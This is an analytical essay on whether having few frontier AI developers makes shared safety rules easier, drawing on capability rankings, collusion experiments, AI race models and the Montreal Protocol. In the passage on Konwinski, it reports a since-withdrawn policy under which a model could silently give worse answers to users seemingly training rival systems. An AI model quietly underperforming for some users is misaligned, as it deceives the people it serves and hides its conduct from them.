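# Regulating a small group of AI developers: do fewer companies make shared rules easier?

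## The claim and the market it describes

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. In late 2026 there are few of them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) work in the United States, and a group of Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, is some months behind. Economists usually consider high market concentration, in which a few companies account for most of an industry's output or capability, a problem.

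Some people in the AI safety debate see an advantage in having only a few AI developers. A rule that limits what developers may build requires each of them to give up something it could have had. All may gain if all hold back, but each gains by pressing ahead while the others wait, which makes this a collective-action problem. They argue that six companies can solve such a problem more easily than sixty could, and that a government can monitor six.

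### How many developers there are

The size of the group depends on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still count. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of seven points represents roughly half a year of progress. The table applies that rate to the best scores that Epoch AI lists for each developer up to mid-June 2026.

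| Developer | Country | Best-scoring model | Score | Months behind the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 161.0 | under 1 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark (April 2026) | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max (May 2026) | 153.2 | 7 |
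| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 149.7 | 10 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 4.3 Beta (April 2026) | 148.9 | 11 |

Two companies share the lead. Four, including those two, are within six months of the top, and at least nine are within a year. The scores are rough, and the uncertainty range for Google's model, 152.5 to 163, overlaps with the ranges of both leaders, so Google may be closer to them than its score suggests. Several other followers may be further behind than they look, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, tune them more heavily to the tests.

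Later scores on a different scale follow much the same pattern. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI 53 points each, Meta's 48, Alibaba's 40 and DeepSeek's 36. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the firm ranked it second. Revenue is more unevenly spread than capability. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

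One can also count the companies that accept the label. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a developer plans to manage the risks of more capable models. The group therefore has two, four, nine or twelve members, depending on the definition, and whoever decides which companies a rule covers is choosing among these definitions, knowingly or not. Statutes use cruder thresholds, such as training computation or revenue.

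### Why there are few

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, attribute the small number of developers to costs. A developer pays a large fixed sum to train a model, much less to adapt it to a particular use, and very little each time it answers a question. Average cost therefore falls as use grows, an effect known as economies of scale. If training costs $100 million, roughly the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, that is $100 per customer with a million customers and $1 per customer with a hundred million. A newcomer has to reach a similar scale before it can match the price. Developers also benefit from economies of scope. The same model can plan a holiday and find errors in code, so one company can serve both markets more cheaply than two companies with a model each.

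The fixed cost of developing a frontier model has grown a lot since GPT-4. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski puts the full cost of a new one in the billions of dollars in his mid-2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That spending covers running models as well as training them, but a new entrant would have to pay for both.

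Even with enough money, a newcomer can struggle to get the chips, engineers and technical knowledge it needs. Frontier training runs on specialised chips, and *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a later version of the same study, cites an estimate that Nvidia held 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. Engineers who can build frontier models take years to train and tend to prefer employers with the most computing power, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to leave. The leading developers also publish less than they did. Google openly described the design behind today's language models in 2017, but in 2023 OpenAI withheld even the size of GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety.

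Vipra and Korinek expected these forces to produce a concentrated market for the most capable models and intense competition among less capable ones. The performance of Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, is consistent with this. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, its best models scored 25 and 26 on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026, while the top five entries scored between 54 and 58. But the barriers do not stop every company, since the phone maker Xiaomi had an open-weight model that scored 46.

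### Four claims in one

The idea that few developers are easier to govern bundles four claims together, and any one of them could hold while the others fail.

The first concerns agreement. Among n parties there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, since each party can pair with n−1 others and multiplying n by n−1 counts every pair twice. Six companies form 15 pairs and sixty form 1,770, or 118 times as many. If each pair has its own dispute to settle, over who is ahead or what counts as a breach, the work of agreeing on a common rule grows roughly with the square of the number of companies. For the group sizes given above, two companies form 1 pair, four form 6, nine form 36 and twelve form 66.

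The formula overstates how much the number of companies matters in the common case where a government writes a single rule for everyone. The government then deals with each company separately, so sixty companies make ten times the work of six. The formula also leaves out how much the companies' interests differ, and a dozen firms with similar interests may agree sooner than two bitter rivals. Easy agreement also doesn't guarantee good rules. Vipra and Korinek point out that developers who test one another's models could quietly agree to be lenient, and this is also easier to arrange among four developers than among forty.

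Verification, meaning a check by someone other than the developer that a rule is being kept, takes work at every company covered. Vipra and Korinek report the view of AI safety researchers that a small number of developers is easier to monitor, and they accept it in their own summary without testing it. The claim is hard to dispute as far as workload goes, since an inspectorate with thirty qualified people can put five in each of six companies but cannot come close to that with sixty. But what the inspectors get to see depends on law or on the companies' consent, and the growing secrecy of the leading developers makes inspection harder.

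A rule also needs a consequence for companies that break it while others comply. In a small group, there are few suspects, and the other companies can respond to a violator they know. But as the group shrinks, each company matters more, so punishing one can do more damage. Vipra and Korinek describe businesses built entirely on access to one model, which would fail if the developer cut them off. A regulator that ordered the model offline would do the same damage. If there are only two suppliers, a government may hesitate to suspend either.

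The last of the four is about haste. In a race to the bottom, competitors cut safety effort step by step because each fears losing to a faster rival, and that fear should be weaker when fewer rivals are close behind. In the extreme case, Vipra and Korinek argue, a monopoly held by a responsible developer would be preferable to breakneck competition because it would give society time to understand the technology and regulate it. But they also argue that capability may grow faster in a concentrated market, because a few large firms earning monopoly profits can put more money into the next model than many small firms could, and can use their buying power to corner chips and talent.

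The record so far gives little support to the hope that a small group of developers will hurry less. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led its index for about a year after March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. Korinek and Vipra counted seven updates to GPT-4 in under 20 months and noticed that OpenAI had repeatedly released one shortly after a rival took first place in a public ranking. Very few companies were competing for that place, and they hurried anyway. A dozen might have hurried more, and game theorists have tried to determine with formal models whether additional competitors have that effect.

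### Using concentration and creating more of it

Some people who want AI development slowed would like there to be even fewer leading companies. They reason that a cautious company with a clear lead could move carefully without being overtaken. They also argue that developers who believe they are in a race will speed up, even if the incentives do not really amount to one, and that fewer developers will believe this if there are fewer competitors. On this view, leading AI companies should merge with their rivals or at least cooperate with them, which economists call horizontal integration.

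The same reasoning counts against vertical integration, where one company owns successive stages of production. If one firm made the chips, another gathered the data, a third trained the basic models and a fourth adapted them for use, all without competitors, any of them could become alarmed and slow the rest, who would have nobody else to turn to. If one company owned all four stages, any slowdown would depend on that company's caution. Competition authorities, by contrast, have generally been more suspicious of mergers between rivals than of mergers along a supply chain. The industry does not look much like the recommended arrangement either. Google, for example, designs its own chips, trains its own models on them and builds the results into its search engine and email.

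Accepting that the market is already concentrated does not commit anyone to this programme. Vipra and Korinek want governments both to keep the market open to new entrants and to hold the leading developers to high standards of safety and quality, much as they regulate public utilities. They list breaking up companies as a last resort. A regulator can follow that advice, take advantage of having few companies to regulate, and still block a merger that would reduce their number.

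Konwinski rejects concentration as a safety measure. He writes that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who may work at the frontier and which lines of research they may follow. His example is an Anthropic policy under which a model could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic withdrew the policy after researchers protested, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make, and writes that "good intentions are not a governance system." He holds that safety comes from many people finding and correcting mistakes, as in medicine and aviation, and proposes a publicly supported research commons with enough computing power to do serious work. This is a strong case against making the group smaller. But Konwinski does not argue that sixty companies would be as easy to inspect as six, so his case is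 weaker against the narrower claim that a small group is easier to oversee.

In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objects that these firms have more economic power than many nations and have shown that they will use it to keep policy from disturbing their business. Without coordinated regulation, they have set up their own forums, where the industry's standards then get made. The danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. If she is right, the concentration that makes these companies easy to identify also makes them hard to regulate.

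Her essay is short and argues from general experience, but Vipra and Korinek give a specific example. Google and Microsoft, among others, lobbied the European Union to place duties on the businesses that use general-purpose models and to spare the companies that make them. Vipra and Korinek add that rules can favor large companies even without lobbying. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so a large company bears it more easily than a small one, and a demanding rule can drive small companies out of the market. A government that intends only to make use of existing concentration may therefore increase it.

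### Few companies and few governments

Even a small group of companies can fall under more than one government. Epoch AI reports that every model to lead the Epoch index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. One American statute could therefore cover every developer at the very top, but not the four Chinese companies in the table. Those companies would be outsiders, meaning developers that can build comparable models but aren't bound by the rule.

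The nine companies answer chiefly to two governments, the United States and China. Two governments form only one pair, the simplest case when counting pairs. But the parts of the claim about checking and punishing lose most of their force when the parties are states, because no court has authority over the two governments as it would over a company that breaks the law.

### Whether the group will stay small

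All four claims depend on the market staying concentrated. Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a legal scholar, doubt that it will. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the textbook definition of a natural monopoly as a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two could. This means C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of production and Q₁ and Q₂ are two parts of the total quantity Q. They write that high fixed costs and low running costs can create a natural monopoly, but only if the fixed costs are large relative to the market. They compare a training cost of perhaps $1 billion and running costs of about $5 billion with the more than $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2025, and conclude that the training cost would not keep out a determined rival.

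Their other main argument is that followers can come close to the leaders for far less money. They cite an estimate from Epoch AI researchers that the training cost of reaching a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost an eighth of that in two years. Capability also rises slowly with computing power, so a model slightly worse than the best needs far less of it. Goldstein and Salib give the example of DeepSeek, whose V3 model of late 2024 far outperformed GPT-4 after a training run of just over $5 million. Critics have objected that this sum omits the research that made the run possible. The reply is that the research is now done and anyone can repeat the run at about that price. Goldstein and Salib also think that a large user base gives less of an advantage in training data than it once did, because developers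 now improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers in simulated environments.

In 2023, Korinek and Vipra saw one model with a clear lead. By November 2024, they counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached third place 17 months after its founding. They called the competition fierce but still found economies of scale and scope that might concentrate the market later.

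The two pairs of authors disagree less about the frontier than their titles suggest. Goldstein and Salib grant that only three or four companies work at the frontier, but argue that customers can soon get something nearly as good elsewhere. That may be enough to keep prices down. For safety, it matters whether a rule applies to whichever companies are ahead or to every company that reaches a fixed level of capability. Since 2023, a rule for the leaders would have covered only a few companies at a time, though not always the same ones. A rule set at some dangerous ability covers more companies as others catch up. In August 2025, only OpenAI had a model at GPT-5's level on the Epoch index. By the middle of June 2026, six other developers had passed that level, two of them with open-weight models, which raised the number of pairs of developers from none to 21.

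## What a race model and market experiments say about numbers

Two kinds of economic theory are relevant to whether a small group of developers will hurry less. One describes a race in which each competitor acts alone and decides how much safety to give up to win. The other covers agreements that solve a collective-action problem and what keeps competitors from breaking them. Both suggest that small groups do better, though for different reasons, and both leave out much of what drives AI companies.

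### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends only on the winner's safety level.

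A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and if e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster to the team.

If every team knows how capable the others are, only the two most capable affect the outcome. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly the probability that its AI is safe. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI is safe multiplied by the value to the runner-up of a rival's success. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose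 a safety level as high as Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

Fewer teams are safer in the model because the leader is further ahead on average, but even two teams are very dangerous. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, n teams divide that range into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the average lead is 1/(n + 1). With e = 1, that is also the expected level of safety, which makes the chance of disaster 67 percent with two teams, 83 percent with five and 91 percent with ten.

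Enmity matters about as much as the number of teams. If enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives five teams a 67 percent chance of disaster, the same as for two teams at full enmity. They suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

The leader's choice of safety level also depends on its particular lead, which can differ greatly from the average. In about 31 percent of random draws, two teams are closer together than the average lead among five. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.05 ahead of its only rival chooses a safety level of 0.05, while one that is 0.4 ahead of the best of nine rivals chooses 0.4. OpenAI and Anthropic, which share the lead, are more like the first case. A small group with two equal leaders may therefore race harder than a large group with one clear leader.

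Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowing teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, expected safety at the same settings is 1/n, slightly higher than the 1/(n + 1) that applies when every team knows everything. Throughout the model, ignorance of all capabilities is never less safe than full knowledge and is usually safer. This is a problem for proposals to have inspectors publish how advanced each company's models are, since a company that learns a rival is just behind has a reason to cut corners.

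More teams make the race more dangerous, with one exception. Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, which the model represents by letting capability range from 0 to some number µ well above 1. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. But an extra team helps only where the race is already fairly safe. With e = 0.5, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 3.8, where the chance of disaster is only about 5 percent with either number. At µ = 2, it is 19 percent with two teams and 44 percent with five.

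Each team in this model chooses its safety level once, and the race ends when one team wins. The teams have no regulator and cannot make a binding agreement. Armstrong and colleagues mention that friendlier teams might agree to be more careful than they otherwise would be, but they don't work out under what conditions such an agreement would last.

### Why small groups keep agreements

Economists have worked that out for prices. Suppose that n identical firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. If all of them charge the same high price, each gets 1/n of a total profit of, say, 1 per round. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes nearly the whole profit for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit after that.

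Whether undercutting pays depends on δ, the weight a firm puts on next round's profit relative to profit now. Keeping the agreement is worth 1/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals 1/(n(1 − δ)). Breaking it is worth 1. A firm therefore keeps the agreement if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. Two firms need a weight of 0.5, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Each additional firm reduces what every firm earns by cooperating but doesn't change the reward for cheating. For AI developers, restraint corresponds to keeping the price high, and pressing ahead while others hold back to undercutting.

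In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) tested the effect of group size in the laboratory. Groups of two to five people played firms that chose how much to produce, with the price falling as total output rose. Pairs held back output to some extent without an explicit agreement. Groups of four or more produced at least as much as theory predicts for firms that act only in their own interest.

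*Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) describes a later experiment with groups of two, four and six, using a market chosen to make the results comparable with the earlier ones. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. In theory, two firms produce 24.75 units each if they maximise their joint profit and 33 each if they act separately. Pairs who couldn't talk produced 28.9 each, halfway between the two. Groups of four produced 19.2 each, slightly below the 19.8 predicted for firms acting separately, and groups of six produced 14.9 each, slightly above the predicted 14.1.

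Other groups could send one another typed messages before each round. The messages weren't binding, yet groups of every size came close to the most profitable output. Pairs came within one unit of that output in 23 percent of rounds without chat and 63 percent with it. Larger groups never came that close without chat, but with it, groups of four did so in 67 percent of rounds and groups of six in 49 percent. Fonseca and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of group size on output once people could chat.

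The number of firms mattered more in an experiment with harsher competition. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, had 168 students set prices from 0 to 100, and the firm with the lowest price won all the customers. Each group played first without chat and then with it. The table gives the average price customers paid.

| Firms in the group | Weight on the future needed in theory | Price without chat | Price with chat |
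|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices fell as the number of firms rose, whether or not the firms could talk. But eight firms that could talk did slightly better than two that couldn't. In theory, eight firms could not sustain a stable agreement, because they would need a 0.875 probability of another round, and after the twentieth round the probability was only 5/6, or 0.83. Fonseca and Normann also let some groups of four talk first and then took the chat away. Without the chat, these groups kept an average price of 67, compared with 6 for groups of four that had not yet talked.

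In an experiment by Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, practice did not replace talking for groups of four. None settled into lasting cooperation over 1,200 rounds, although pairs cooperated more and more. The number of firms may also matter only because it changes how much a firm gains by cheating. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports no direct effect of the number of firms when the incentive to collude stays the same.

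These experiments support the claim that a few developers can agree more easily than many, but the advantage is largest when the parties cannot talk. Six or eight companies that can negotiate may coordinate better than four that can't. But competition law in most countries forbids rivals to talk about prices, an uncomfortable precedent for the AI executives who called in September 2026 for slowing down together.

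### Whether AI companies get another round

Students in a laboratory play identical firms for small sums and see exactly what the others did after every round. AI companies differ in strength, keep much of their work secret and, most importantly, may not get another round. Firms keep to a price agreement because they would lose future profit if they cheated, but that threat does not deter a company that expects cheating to win it the whole market for good.

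An agreement is harder to sustain when the contest may end before the next round. Suppose a company puts a weight of 0.9 on the next round, but there is only an even chance that the contest will still be open by then. The effective weight is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is too low to sustain an agreement even between two companies. Having few companies would therefore not be enough to sustain an agreement in a race that one breakthrough decides.

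Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), call the case for a definite endpoint to AI development speculative. They describe another possible outcome, a perpetual race in which companies try to stay ahead but none ever wins. They also question how much being first is worth, because a company that arrives later can learn from the leader's research, knows more about the market and faces less uncertainty about regulation.

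The record since 2023 looks more like a perpetual race, because the lead has changed hands often. In such a race, the other companies can respond when one breaks an agreement. That could change if AI begins to do most AI research. Askell and colleagues note that gaps between companies would probably widen if progress became extremely rapid, and that a company far enough ahead could use its lead to undermine the others.

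Askell and colleagues also list reasons for a company to invest in safety that don't depend on how many rivals it has. Customers who recognise an unsafe product will pay less for it or refuse to buy it. Courts can make a company pay for the harm it causes, and regulators can impose rules and fines. They consider all three weaker for AI than for most products. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and the company may not have to pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. It was also unclear who would be liable for harm done by an autonomous system.

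Cooperation between companies could make up for some of this weakness. According to Askell and colleagues, it is more likely when

- the companies trust one another,
- they gain a lot if all of them cooperate,
- a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't,
- a company gains little by cheating on the others, and
- they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The number of companies is not on this list, but it can affect several of the items, as the price condition shows for the gain from cheating. A liability law or a safety standard can affect them too, so a dozen companies that face heavy damages for a reckless release may be more careful than three that face none.

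### Restraint between two rivals

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) builds a two-firm model around the last item on the list, a shared loss. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a constant fraction g of that maximum. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays within what current safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

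Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if they raced at full speed, and that safety advances half as fast. If both firms slow to the pace of safety, their profits grow by 5 percent a year. They are better off holding back together only if racing carries a risk equivalent to a disaster rate of at least 5 percent a year. In general, that rate has to be at least (1 − g) times the growth in profit from racing, where g is the pace of safety as a fraction of full racing speed.

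That is what the firms would prefer jointly, but each is also tempted to get ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium (neither firm gains by changing course alone) and lasting restraint between equals is not. In a middle range, both are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. When the danger is high, only restraint is an equilibrium, even without government help. But the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. In the example above, a risk of 3 percent a year would not make even two firms hold back, though the public would find it intolerable.

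Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide a more capable model before release can gain a longer lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore stress openness about internal capabilities, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* such knowledge increases the danger. The two results are compatible because knowing that a rival is close helps protect an agreement if someone can respond to a breach, but otherwise encourages risk-taking. Publishing companies' capabilities without any agreement on restraint could therefore do harm.

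Having a clear leader doesn't remove the danger either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar two-player game. An unsafe move advances a player one and a half steps instead of one and brings a higher immediate payoff, whatever the rival does, but it adds to the player's own risk of a setback. After an unknown number of rounds, whoever is ahead wins a prize.

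In the Armstrong model, a reckless team that loses the race does no damage. Real developers release models long before anyone has won, so a trailing developer that takes risks with safety can cause harm without taking the lead. In that case, a wide gap makes the leader safer but also makes its followers more dangerous.

### How much one more lab adds

Several recent models have only two players, so they can't show how the number of developers affects the outcome. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, describes a race between two equal players and lists that setup among its limitations. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) varies the number of labs.

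His model covers the period between an AI that automates AI engineering and one that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab uses a fixed 5 percent of its computing power for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and research on more capable models. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. A lab that reaches the more advanced AI early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

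Delay reduces the danger by giving safety knowledge more time to build up. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the hazard, a running total of the danger, by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. The second grows because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from. The required reduction is 5.0 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. An industry that chose one speed for all labs would require a reduction of only 0.25 percent.

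| Who sets the speed | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| A common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the 75 percent risk for three labs as an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of the contest so that three labs spend half their computing power on capability research. The figures are therefore not forecasts, but the differences between the rows are informative. Going from three labs to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common rule for three labs lowers it by 69. If the contest is half as decisive, for instance because customers can easily switch to a later model, the risk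 with three labs falls to 49 percent, slightly below the risk with two.

The table also assumes that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. Gan tries the alternative, in which each lab adds a fixed danger of its own. In that case, each lab's motive to race weakens as the number of labs grows beyond three, because each has a smaller chance of winning the prize. The total risk still rises with each lab added from one to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

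In this model, having fewer labs also helps when one lab slows down slightly on its own. With two labs, the other always slows down a little too. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab has at stake apart from the prize, and with five, only if it is worth more than fifteen times that stake. Otherwise they speed up. When there are only two labs, the rival becomes the more likely winner and has less to gain from going faster. In a larger group, each rival is still more likely to lose than to win, and better odds can give it more reason to race. Even so, Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs.

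Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms from a different assumption, that the industry's total resources are fixed and divided among the firms. When the industry is more fragmented, firms shift more of their resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, they race even though they can expect success to leave them worse off. A merger helps in some circumstances, but limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public project can also help.

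Competition can also make companies wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may delay its release so that a rival tries out the technology first and bears the risk. When being first is valuable enough, the firms release too early, and this is more likely the more similar their technologies are. The leading developers all build large language models in broadly similar ways, so they seem more likely to release too early than to wait.

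The results of these models differ more in the size of the effect than in its direction. Adding competitors usually increases the danger, and a common rule reduces it far more than removing one or two competitors does. None of the models includes the work of negotiating and enforcing such a rule, which is where the market experiments suggest small groups have their advantage.

### Merging down to one

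If fewer competitors are safer, one might be safest of all. Armstrong and colleagues considered mergers the most useful way to reduce the number of teams. Some later plans would combine all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, in a single project. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine this idea in their essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*

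They accept that a merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams within the project could still compete, and regulation might have restrained separate companies anyway. A merger would also end the useful side of competition, in which companies examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

The effect on the race with China is less certain. A project with all the West's computing power might move faster and build a larger lead, which would let it slow down later, when caution matters most. But China might respond by merging its own projects. The Western project might also become bureaucratic and less inventive, or provoke attempts to hold it back, such as a blockade of Taiwan. And if governments had justified the merger as a way to beat China, pausing would be politically harder, even with a comfortable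 lead. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the merger could make this race either more or less intense.

The effect on theft is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could get more government help, but it would also be a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks.

Davidson and Hadshar call a merger "probably net bad," mainly because they fear a small group could use the single project to seize control, though they stress how unsure they are. The project would be closely tied to the US government, with no Western competitor expert enough to expose misconduct and no commercial pressure to share its best systems. Formal rules could limit the project, but it could abandon them more easily than separate companies could escape competition. Davidson and Hadshar would view a merger more favorably if regulation proved unable to restrain several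 companies, or if only a single project could protect its models from theft.

Their essay weighs considerations without measuring them, and readers who fear losing control of AI more than they fear a coup could accept most of it and still favour a merger. But it does expose a gap in the race models, where losing a competitor only removes that company's share of the danger. In practice, the remaining companies also lose a rival that could have checked their work.

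## The Montreal Protocol and the makers of CFCs

Race models suggest that a common rule can do a lot of good, but they don't explain how companies and governments agree on one. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the best example of such an agreement in an industry with few producers. Under this treaty, countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In the upper atmosphere, CFCs release chlorine that destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light, a cause of skin cancer.

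Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, count fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers. In the mid-1970s, the American company DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Including smaller producers, there were at least nine. The Scientist's *Industry Briefs* names eight companies that agreed to share toxicity tests on a substitute, and Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers, was not among them. The industry was therefore about as small as the group of frontier AI developers is now.

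### How DuPont came to support limits

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying ozone. DuPont promised to stop making the chemicals if credible research showed a significant threat, but it asked Congress to wait two or three years for that research. It also warned that the industries involved employed more than 200,000 Americans. According to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007), a senior DuPont executive told senators that the theory was "purely speculative."

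Americans had already cut their purchases of spray cans by more than half when the US government banned CFCs in nearly all of them in 1978. European governments refused to follow. Maxwell and Briscoe report that US producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market because of the ban and were left with spare factories, which kept prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont now had less to lose from further limits and a reason to want its European rivals to face the same limits.

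DuPont still took years to change its position. In the early 1980s, scientists lowered their estimates of ozone loss and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules, so the company stopped funding its research on substitutes. It had already identified several, but they were either too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs.

In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, two DuPont scientists modelled the effect of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. In September 1986, DuPont announced its support for international limits.

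Maxwell and Briscoe argue that profit mattered as much as science. DuPont was earning little from the two main CFCs, and it expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. The substitutes were also hard to make, so few companies could compete. But customers wouldn't pay those prices while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to take CFCs off the market everywhere. It didn't want American rules alone, and *Du Pont*, a critical case study, quotes its 1987 testimony to Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation."

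In March 1988, a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. A company representative told Congress that nobody had that week discussed the financial effects, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that managers had settled the commercial question in 1986.

### How the treaty worked

More than sixty countries negotiated in Montreal. The United States had proposed cutting CFCs by 95 percent, and the European Community had proposed a freeze. They settled on a 50 percent cut by 1998. In 1990, members agreed to end production by 2000.

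The limits applied to each country's production and consumption. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that made 100 tonnes, imported 10 and exported 30 consumed 80. Governments could check these figures at factories and ports without inspecting millions of refrigerators. The producers' trade association already had a reliable system for reporting output, which DuPont had helped develop.

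The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out. From January 1990, Article 4 barred members from importing CFCs from non-members. From 1993, a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members from its consumption, according to the treaty text in East Germany's official gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). If the 30 tonnes in the example went to a non-member, the exporting country's consumption would count as 110 tonnes instead of 80, leaving less of its allowance for customers at home.

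The economist Scott Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that members also banned trade with non-members in products containing CFCs. Negotiators had meant to extend the ban to products made with CFCs but not containing them, until experts concluded that this was not feasible.

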